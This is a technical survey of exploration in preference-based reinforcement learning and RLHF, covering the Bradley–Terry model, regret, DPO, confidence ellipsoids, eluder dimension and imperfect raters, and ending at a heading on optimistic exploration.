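# Exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning: optimism, pessimism, randomisation and active queries

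## Learning to act from comparisons: the problem and its three costs

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent with comparisons of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward as it acts and learns to maximise the total. Here, instead of a reward, a person called the rater says which of two behaviours is better, and the agent learns how to act from many such answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to adapt language models to what people want.

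The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify, such as a good backflip or a helpful reply. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, takes up a person's time, and concerns only behaviour the agent has already produced. The agent therefore has to decide what to try and which pairs to show the rater.

The theory began with search engines. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted to tune a ranking function from users' clicks. Clicks make a poor absolute score because people click on higher results whatever their relevance, but clicks on a page that mixes results from two rankings show which ranking users prefer. Yue and Joachims called this the dueling bandits problem, after the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. In *Deep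 Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) then trained neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people to compare clips one to two seconds long. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the first bounds for problems with many states that hold after a finite number of steps; the one earlier proof they knew of covered only the limit of infinitely many steps.

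### One round

The agent acts in a Markov decision process. At each step it is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The episode ends after $H$ steps, and the sequence $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$ is called a trajectory. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The theory assumes that the rater's judgements are based on a reward function $r$, which the agent never observes. The total reward along a trajectory is $r(\tau)$, and the value $V^\pi$ of a policy is the average of $r(\tau)$ when the agent follows $\pi$.

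Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, and Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work with the same protocol. In round $t$:

1. The agent chooses two policies, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_t'$.
2. It runs each of them once and obtains two trajectories, $\tau_t$ and $\tau_t'$.
3. It decides whether to ask the rater about this pair.
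4. If it asks, it receives one bit: 1 if the rater prefers $\tau_t$, 0 if the rater prefers $\tau_t'$.

In a round without a question, the agent still learns how the environment responds to its actions, but it learns nothing about the reward.

To get from bits back to rewards, one needs an assumption about how raters answer. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

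If the first trajectory is worth 1 more than the second, the rater prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 3 about 95%, and a gap of 5 about 99.3%. Only the difference enters the formula, so comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward. The probability curve flattens at both ends, so a learner can hardly tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6, which gives 99.8%. This flattening enters theorems through the curvature constant $\kappa$, the inverse of the curve's smallest slope. If rewards can differ by at most $R$, then $\kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, which is about 5 for $R = 1$ and about 22,000 for $R = 10$.

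A rater who never errs can be worse than a noisy one, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. A risky policy earns 1 in one episode out of ten and 0 otherwise, while a safe policy always earns 0.01. The risky policy earns ten times as much on average, yet a perfectly reliable rater prefers the safe one's trajectory nine times out of ten. A Bradley–Terry rater would pick the risky policy in about 52% of comparisons, because how often it favours the better trajectory depends on the gap in reward. Its answers are nearly a coin toss when the gap is 0.01 and clearly favour the better trajectory when it is 0.99. Xu and colleagues also prove that with noiseless answers three policies can beat one another in a cycle, so none beats both of the others.

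Real raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the model, the error rate falls to zero as the difference between the two options grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people keep making mistakes even when the difference is enormous.

### Regret and suboptimality

There are two ways to score a learner. Regret adds up the value lost during learning. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy. Since the agent runs two policies per round, its regret over $T$ rounds is

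$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(2V^* - V^{\pi_t} - V^{\pi_t'}\big).$$

Wu and Sun leave out the factor of one half, so their regret is twice this quantity. Suboptimality ignores the learning period and scores only the policy $\hat\pi$ that the agent returns at the end:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = V^* - V^{\hat\pi}.$$

A bound on regret also gives a bound on suboptimality. If we pick one of the $T$ rounds at random and toss a coin to choose which of its two policies to return, the expected suboptimality is exactly $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. Regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ therefore yields a policy with expected suboptimality of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. This does not guarantee that the policy from the last round is good, which is why Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse one variant of their algorithm for regret and another for suboptimality.

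The two aims conflict because gathering information incurs regret. An agent that compares the best policy with itself has zero regret but learns nothing about the reward. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, uses this fact in an algorithm that compares $K$ options until one remains, then duels the survivor with itself for the remaining rounds. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which the best option's chance of beating the runner-up exceeds one half, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is of order $(K/\Delta)\log T$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Regret here means lost winning probability, and the proof requires the options to have a consistent order, as they do under Bradley–Terry.

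Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, made the conflict precise for ordinary bandits, where the learner sees rewards. Suppose a learner's expected regret after $n$ rounds stays below a constant times $f(n)$ for every set of options whose rewards are 0 or 1. Then for any three or more such options with distinct success rates below 1, there is an ordering in which the learner's expected suboptimality is at least $\frac{\Delta}{2}e^{-D f(n)}$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap in mean reward between the two best options and $D$ is a constant. The best achievable $f$ is $\log n$, and with it suboptimality can fall no faster than a power of $n$. Trying every option equally often makes it fall exponentially. They contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where every wrong choice harms a patient and regret is the right measure,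 with a test of face creams, where only the product that goes on sale matters. The theorem describes the long run, and they also show that a low-regret strategy can return the better option when $n$ is small or moderate.

### What learning costs

An agent uses steps in the environment, answers from the rater, and computing time. Xu and colleagues count the first two separately because a comparison is usually harder to obtain than a step, since a simulator can run for much longer than a rater can work. Wu and Sun likewise report the number of questions, called the query complexity, alongside the regret. An algorithm that asks a question in each of $T$ rounds has a query complexity of $T$, even if it learns little from most of the answers.

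In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari agents did less well with 5,500 comparisons. They matched or beat ordinary training in some games but fell short in others, and in Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Raters took three to five seconds per question on average. The researchers estimated that a day of computing for one game cost about $25 and 5,000 labels about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels already brought diminishing returns. That conclusion does not carry over from unskilled raters comparing two-second clips to raters judging a long proof.

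Computing time is the easiest of the three costs to overlook in a theorem, because a regret bound counts rounds, not how long the agent takes to find its next pair of policies. Wu and Sun point out that earlier algorithms with good regret bounds are intractable even when there are few enough states to list in a table. Other work avoids part of the difficulty by assuming an RL oracle, a subroutine that returns a near-optimal policy for any given reward function. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues make this assumption and argue that it is mild because standard algorithms satisfy it in several settings. Their bound does not include any steps the oracle needs to take in the environment.

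### Fixed data and online collection

The protocol above describes the online setting, in which the agent chooses each pair based on earlier answers. In the offline setting, the agent learns from a fixed set of comparisons and cannot request more. Offline learning avoids exploration but needs data that already cover the behaviour of good policies. As Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note, this leaves the exploration problem to whoever collects the data.

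Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of gathering all labels at the start of training, using a program that answered according to the true score. The reward estimate fitted the agent's clumsy early behaviour and became inaccurate as the agent improved. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Their online method trained several reward estimates and asked about the clips on which these disagreed most, a crude rule that did worse than random selection in some tasks.

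### Language models as a one-step problem

For a language model the state is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and the episode ends there. (One can also treat every token as an action; since each token simply joins the text so far, the environment then holds no surprises.) Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples, and penalises departures from it:

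$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the KL weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model where the learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

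The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective for one prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by 1, and the reference model produces the better one with odds of one to a million. At $\beta = 1$, its odds under $\pi^*$ rise to 2.7 to a million. At $\beta = 0.05$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, and $\pi^*$ picks the better response more than 99% of the time.

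The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Writing $y_+$ for the response that the rater preferred and $y_-$ for the other, one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons by minimising

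$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)\right].$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training step raises the probability of $y_+$ and lowers that of $y_-$, with a larger change when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is still present through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the ratios, though it is no longer a separate term. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the usual two-stage training with a separate reward model. DPO saves computation, but in this form it still learns from a fixed set of comparisons and does not address how to choose the pairs.

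### Why a learner has to explore

A learner can miss the best option if it follows the obvious strategy of always comparing the two that currently look best. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner has compared A with B many times and knows that B is better by 0.5. It has never tried C, and its initial guess was that C is worse than both. It will therefore keep comparing A with B. Their average value is 0.75 below C's, so it loses 0.75 per round, or 7,500 over 10,000 rounds. Further answers only make it more certain that B beats A, and it learns nothing about C.

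Language models trained in this way have the same problem. Online DPO refits the policy to all comparisons so far, samples two responses from the new policy, asks which is better, and repeats. In the one-in-a-million case above, an early pair has about a two-in-a-million chance of containing the better response. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that Online DPO can fail in this way for every $\beta$ below about 0.087. For each such $\beta$ there is a problem with one prompt, two responses and a suitable reference policy in which, with a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy from the first $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best $J_\beta$ by at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ but only six at $\beta = 0.05$, so the bound is large only when the penalty is very weak. The result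 also relies on a reference policy that almost never produces the better response. Xie and colleagues add that DPO on a fixed data set fails for the same reason, so sampling from the current model does not solve the problem by itself.

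## Estimating a reward from comparisons and measuring the uncertainty

To explore, an agent needs to know how uncertain each option's value is. In the example with options A, B and C, thousands of comparisons between A and B leave C's value as uncertain as it was at the start. The calculation that estimates the reward from the answers also measures this uncertainty.

### From answers to an estimate

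Most of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each trajectory $\tau$ has $d$ feature totals $\phi(\tau)$, and its reward is $r(\tau) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(\tau)\rangle$ with unknown weights $\theta^*$. For the $k$-th comparison, let $x_k = \phi(\tau_k) - \phi(\tau_k')$ be the difference in features, and let $y_k$ be 1 if the rater prefers $\tau_k$ and 0 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

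$$P(y_k = 1) = \sigma(\langle \theta^*, x_k\rangle),$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_t$ is the weight vector that makes the answers received before round $t$ most probable. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = -\sum_{k<t}\Big[y_k \log\sigma(\langle\theta,x_k\rangle) + (1-y_k)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,x_k\rangle)\Big]$$

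over all $\theta$ of length at most $B$. This function is convex, so standard solvers find the minimum quickly.

Suppose responses have two features, politeness and accuracy. The agent asks about 24 pairs that differ by one unit of politeness and have the same accuracy, so every $x_k = (1, 0)$, and the rater prefers the politer response 18 times. The likelihood peaks where $\sigma(\theta_1) = 18/24$, which gives $\theta_1 = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. Every value of $\theta_2$ fits the answers equally well. If the rater had preferred the politer response all 24 times, the likelihood would keep rising as $\theta_1$ grew, and only the bound $B$ would keep the estimate finite.

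Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this estimate converges when the true reward is linear. They proved the same for raters who rank $K$ options at once. Fitting the whole ranking and splitting it into pairs both give estimates that converge, but fitting the whole ranking makes better use of the data when the dataset is large.

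### What comparisons leave open

Any feature with the same total on every trajectory cancels in $x_k$, so its weight stays unknown. Comparing whole trajectories also does not determine the reward of each step. Say an agent enters room A or room B and then picks up one of two objects there, and two reward functions differ only in room A. The first assigns 0 to entering A and 1 and 3 to its objects. The second assigns 1 to entering A and 0 and 2 to its objects. The totals for A are 1 and 3 under both functions, so no comparison of full episodes can distinguish them.

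The general form of this change is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$ to the reward of each step. Over an episode, the additions cancel except for the first and last terms. If $\Phi$ has the same value at all starting states and is zero at the end, every trajectory's total reward shifts by the same constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the order of trajectories stays the same under such shaping, when the reward is multiplied by a positive number, and when the reward of transitions that cannot occur is changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that shaping step rewards and scaling them by a positive number correspond exactly to multiplying the total by a positive number and adding a constant.

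This ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy, because policies keep their ranking when every total shifts equally. An agent can use any reward function with the right totals in a standard planner. But the learned rewards for individual steps do not reliably show which action earned the credit. The ambiguity also rules out methods that need observed step rewards. Xu and colleagues point out that Q-learning and value iteration, two standard ways to compute the value of each action, generally do not apply directly to comparisons.

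The rater's errors help to determine the scale of the reward. If the safe policy in the earlier example earned 0.9 instead of 0.01, it would be the better of the two policies, but an infallible rater would still give the same answers. With a Bradley–Terry rater, we can infer the size of the gap in reward from how often the rater errs.

### The design matrix and the confidence set

The agent keeps track of what it has measured in the design matrix

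$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k<t} x_k x_k^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty of a pair with feature difference $x$ is

$$\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}.$$

In the example, with $\lambda = 1$, the 24 comparisons give a diagonal matrix with entries 25 and 1. A pair that differs by one unit in politeness alone has uncertainty $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, while a pair that differs by one unit in accuracy alone has uncertainty 1, the same as before the first question. A pair that differs by one unit in both has uncertainty $\sqrt{1/25 + 1} \approx 1.02$, nearly all of it from accuracy. One more question about politeness would lower 0.2 to 0.196, while one question about accuracy would lower 1 to 0.71. The agent can calculate these reductions before it asks, because $V_t$ depends on the pairs and not on the answers.

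To turn these relative numbers into error bars on the reward, one needs a scale factor. Lemma 3.1 of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2025) provides it under three assumptions: the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is linear with weights of length at most $B$, and the features are bounded. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights then lie in the ellipsoid

$$\big\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le \rho_t\big\}, \qquad \rho_t^2 = O\Big(\kappa\big[\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + d\log\tfrac{t}{d}\big] + \lambda\Big),$$

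in every round $t$ at once. Here $\|v\|_{V_t} = \sqrt{v^\top V_t v}$, and $\kappa$ is the curvature constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true reward gap of any pair is within $\rho_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ of the estimated gap. In the example the error bar for accuracy is five times as wide as the one for politeness.

The proof rests on how sharply the loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ curves:

1. The second derivative of $\mathcal{L}_t$ is a sum of the matrices $x_k x_k^\top$, each weighted by the slope of the preference curve at that pair's gap. No slope is smaller than $1/\kappa$.
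2. Since $\hat\theta_t$ minimises the loss, the loss at $\theta^*$ exceeds the minimum by at least $\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sum_k \langle\theta^* - \hat\theta_t, x_k\rangle^2$.
3. With probability $1-\delta$, the excess is at most of order $\log(1/\delta) + d\log(t/d)$. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues take this bound from work by Lee, Yun and Jun (2024).
4. Multiplying by $2\kappa$ bounds the squared error over the pairs compared so far, and the $\lambda$ in $V_t$ adds the last term.

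The lemma holds even when the agent chooses each pair based on earlier answers, which invalidates many textbook confidence intervals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists such adaptive data as one obstacle to valid intervals, along with differences between raters and incorrect preference models. The lemma assumes that raters do not differ and that the preference model is correct.

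### The price of a flat preference curve

For Bradley–Terry, the slope of the preference curve at a gap $z$ is

$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}}.$$

The slope of the logistic function falls as $z$ moves away from zero in either direction, so over all gaps up to $R$ the slope is smallest at $R$. The inverse of this smallest slope is $\kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$.

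| Reward range $R$ | $\kappa$ | $\sqrt{\kappa}$ | Chance that the rater picks the worse option at a gap of $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 27% |
| 5 | 150 | 12 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 148 | 0.0045% |

At a gap of 10, a thousand answers about the same pair will be unanimous about 96% of the time, so a unanimous record does little to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 15. After $n$ comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\sigma'(z)}$. In the worst case this is $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$, so the width of an error bar naturally scales with $\sqrt\kappa$, and the number of comparisons needed for a given width scales with $\kappa$.

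Earlier bounds often depend more strongly on $\kappa$. The radius in Zhu and colleagues' 2023 analysis contains a full factor of $\kappa$, where Lemma 3.1 has $\sqrt\kappa$. At $R = 10$, this makes the ellipsoid in Lemma 3.1 about 148 times narrower, with other constants equal. Regret bounds differ in the same way: Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) have $\kappa$ for problems with few enough states to list, while Wu and Sun (2023) and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2025) have $\sqrt\kappa$. Both factors are squared in bounds on the number of comparisons an agent needs to reach a target suboptimality $\epsilon$. The bound in Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) is on the order of $\kappa^2 d^3/\epsilon^2$, which Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduced to $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$.

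In Wu and Sun's general setting, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the Bradley–Terry $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with the episode length $H$. This growth comes from the logistic curve rather than from the use of comparisons. Wu and Sun note that $\kappa = 2$ for a rater whose preference probability is linear in the reward gap $z$, equal to $(1+z)/2$ for $z$ between $-1$ and 1.

$V_t$ also gives every comparison full weight, although a pair with a gap of 5 yields only about one thirty-eighth as much information as an evenly matched pair. Weighting each comparison by the slope of the curve at its gap removes the factor of $\kappa$ from the confidence set. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues decided against this because $V_t$ is faster to update and because, in a 2024 analysis by Das and colleagues, the factor still appeared in the regret bound. How much a large $R$ harms an agent also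 depends on its comparator, since comparing options of similar value keeps the gap small, where the curve is steep.

### From uncertainty to regret

An agent with $d$ features cannot stay uncertain about the pairs it compares. Each comparison in a poorly measured direction makes that direction better measured, and there are only $d$ independent directions. The elliptical potential lemma puts a number on this. If no feature difference is longer than $L$, then

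$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big\{1, \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\big\} \le 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

The proof uses the determinant of $V_t$, which measures how much the agent has learned. Adding the comparison $x_t$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$. The determinant starts at $\lambda^d$ and is at most $(\lambda + TL^2/d)^d$ after $T$ comparisons, so the product of these factors is at most $(1+TL^2/(d\lambda))^d$. Taking logarithms and using $\min\{1,u\} \le 2\log(1+u)$ gives the lemma. If every comparison is the same unit vector and $\lambda = 1$, the squared uncertainties are $1, \frac12, \frac13, \ldots$, and their sum grows like $\log T$.

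Now suppose that the agent's rule for choosing pairs keeps the loss in each round below a constant times $\rho_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. Exploration rules exist to guarantee something of this kind. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the sum of squares into a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}^2} = O\big(\sqrt{dT\log T}\big).$$

Since $\rho_T$ is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d\log T}$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 2$ and $L = \lambda = 1$, the uncertainties add up to at most 584 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.058 per round on average, and to at most about 7,200 over a million rounds, or 0.007 per round.

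Sequential tasks need one more step in the proof because regret concerns a policy's average behaviour, whereas $V_t$ contains the features of single trajectories, which depend on chance. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the sum of the expected uncertainties is at most twice the sum of the observed ones, plus a term that does not grow with $T$, so the regret bound keeps its $\sqrt T$ rate.

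*Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) traces the lemma's use in linear bandits, where the learner sees noisy rewards, to 2008 and extends the lemma to starting matrices close to zero. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) constructs a sequence with a single feature for which the uncertainties add up to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so removing the logarithm would require a different proof.

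### Rewards that are not linear

Neural reward models have no fixed feature vector, so there is no $V_t$ or ellipsoid. The agent can instead keep every reward function whose loss on the answers is close to the minimum. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a simple version for a finite class of $N$ reward functions with values between 0 and 1. With probability $1-\delta$, the squared errors of the maximum likelihood estimate, summed over the pairs already compared, are at most a constant times $\log(N/\delta)$. This bound replaces the ellipsoid, but on its own it does not bound the error on pairs the agent has not compared.

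Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced the eluder dimension to close that gap. It is defined for a class of functions and a tolerance $\epsilon$. A new point is dependent on earlier points if any two functions in the class whose root summed squared difference on those points is at most $\epsilon$ also differ by at most $\epsilon$ on the new one. Otherwise it is independent, and knowing the function's values at the earlier points may not be enough to predict its value at the new one to within $\epsilon$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some tolerance $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, every point is independent of the points before it.

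For linear rewards with $d$ features, this length is of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, much like the right-hand side of the elliptical potential lemma. It can be far larger for other classes. If exactly one of a million options is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a learner can try almost all of them without finding the one worth 1, so the eluder dimension is close to a million. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) lists the classes for which Russo and Van Roy had upper bounds: functions on finitely many inputs, linear functions, and linear functions passed through a curve whose slope stays away from zero.

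That condition on the slope reintroduces $\kappa$. *Eluder dimension: localise it!* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) proves that for logistic models with enough features, the eluder dimension over the whole class, measured with the log-loss, grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Any regret bound with this dimension in its leading term therefore also grows exponentially. To remedy this, the paper measures the dimension only over functions close to the true one.

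Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, object that an agent first has to get close, and that the regret it accumulates before then grows linearly with $T$ in the logistic case. Their own definition covers the full class but weights surprises by the slope of the preference curve. If a candidate reward function misjudges the gap of a pair by $e$, and the curve has slope $s$ at the true gap, the pair counts as a surprise only when $s e^2$ exceeds $\epsilon^2$. A large error where the curve is flat counts for little because it hardly changes the rater's answers. For linear rewards, this dimension is again of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, with no factor of $\kappa$.

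They use it to bound the regret of an optimistic algorithm for one-step problems. The rater must follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards must be bounded, and the true reward function must belong to the class. Let $D$ be their eluder dimension and $N$ the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T D\log N} + \kappa D^2\log N,$$

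which for linear rewards becomes $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^3$. Earlier bounds for linear dueling bandits were of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$. The improvement is possible because a learner that does well ends up comparing options close to the best one with each other, where the curve is steepest.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as observed rewards. This holds in the long run, which can take a very large number of rounds to reach. For $d = 10$ and $R = 10$, the second term is about 22 million and, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes it only after about $5\times10^{12}$ rounds. At $R = 1$ this takes about 260,000 rounds. The new bound beats $\kappa d\sqrt T$ much sooner, once $T$ exceeds $d^4$, which is 10,000 rounds here. For general function classes, nobody yet has an efficient way to run the algorithm.

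### Raters who do not fit the model

All of these error bars depend on the assumption that the rater's answers come from one reward function through a known curve. Preferences can form a cycle in two ways, and only one of them violates this assumption.

Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns cycles between policies. Suppose that policy A earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B earns 1, 6 or 8, and C earns 3, 5 or 7. With an infallible rater, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three policies earn 5 on average. The cycle remains with a Bradley–Terry rater, but the probabilities fall to 50.3%, 53% and 53%. An algorithm that looks for a winner by running duels between policies can go wrong here. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the better policy's probability of winning exceeds one half by at least a constant times the difference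 in value. An agent that fits a reward to trajectories and then averages it for each policy does not need this assumption, because averages cannot form a cycle.

A cycle between individual trajectories is more serious. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If a rater instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, then after equally many comparisons of each pair, the maximum likelihood estimate gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. $V_t$ keeps growing with more comparisons, so the agent's estimated uncertainty keeps shrinking while its predictions remain off by 20 percentage points on every pair. General preference models avoid this by dropping the reward function, and researchers mostly analyse them with a KL penalty.

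Developers usually collect answers from many people and increasingly from other models, which disagree with one another. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study $M$ sources that all judge the same pair in each round. An ideal rater would prefer the first trajectory with some probability, and each source may deviate from that probability. The deviations of any one source add up to at most $\omega$ over $T$ rounds. Shi and colleagues count regret in lost winning probability against a fixed comparator. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

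$$\max\big\{\sqrt{T/M},\ \omega\big\}.$$

The first term is the usual loss from noisy answers, which falls as sources are added. The second term can be explained with two possible worlds. One action is better by $\omega/T$ in the first world, and another action is better by the same amount in the second. In both worlds every source answers by tossing a coin, which stays within the budget. The answers therefore contain no information about which world is real, so the learner picks the worse action half the time on average and loses about $\omega/2$.

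Ignoring the imperfection can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all answers and treats them as unbiased has regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$, up to a maximum of order $T$. The bias shifts the estimate, and a confidence set sized only for random noise no longer contains the true reward. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most, because a biased answer distorts the estimate most where little other data can correct it. When the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions and the reward is linear, the regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{T/M} + d\omega$. If the agent must also learn the environment, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt T$ that does not shrink with $M$, because extra raters judge the same trajectory and add no new experience of the environment.

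With 10,000 rounds and four sources, $\sqrt{T/M}$ is 50, so the sources may deviate by only half a percentage point per comparison before the bias dominates. A constant bias of five points in one source adds up to 500 over those rounds, and since this total grows in proportion to $T$, so does the guaranteed minimum regret. The algorithm also needs an upper bound on $\omega$ in advance, and its guarantee does not hold if the true value exceeds that bound.

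Some departures from the ideal are easier to handle because one can build them into the preference curve. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time replaces $\sigma(z)$ with $0.9\,\sigma(z) + 0.05$. Without this correction, the answer probabilities deviate from Bradley–Terry by 0.0231 on every pair with a gap of 1, which adds up to 231 over 10,000 such rounds. With the corrected curve the deviation is zero, and $\kappa$ rises by only 11%. The correction works because the error rate is known and the same for every pair. No such curve corrects for a rater who consistently prefers longer answers regardless of their quality, and more answers from that rater only make the agent more confident in the wrong reward.

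## Optimistic exploration: choosing what might be best

An optimistic agent ranks its options by the highest value consistent with its data. Suppose it can directly observe the rewards of two options, A and B. It has tried A often and estimates its value at 0.6, with an error bar of 0.1. It estimates B at 0.5, with an error bar of 0.4 because it has tried B only one sixteenth as often. An agent that goes by the estimates alone picks A. An optimistic agent adds the error bar to each estimate as a bonus, which gives 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so it picks B. If B turns out to be worth 0.8, the agent has found the better option. If B is worth only 0.4, further trials bring the estimate close to that value, and the agent goes back to A once B's error bar falls below 0.3.

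This rule limits how much the agent can lose by choosing the wrong option. As long as the true values lie within the error bars, the best option is worth at most its estimate plus its bonus, and the chosen option has the highest such sum. That sum exceeds the chosen option's true value by at most twice its bonus, so the agent loses no more than that, and each trial of the option shrinks its bonus.

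### Keeping every policy that could be best

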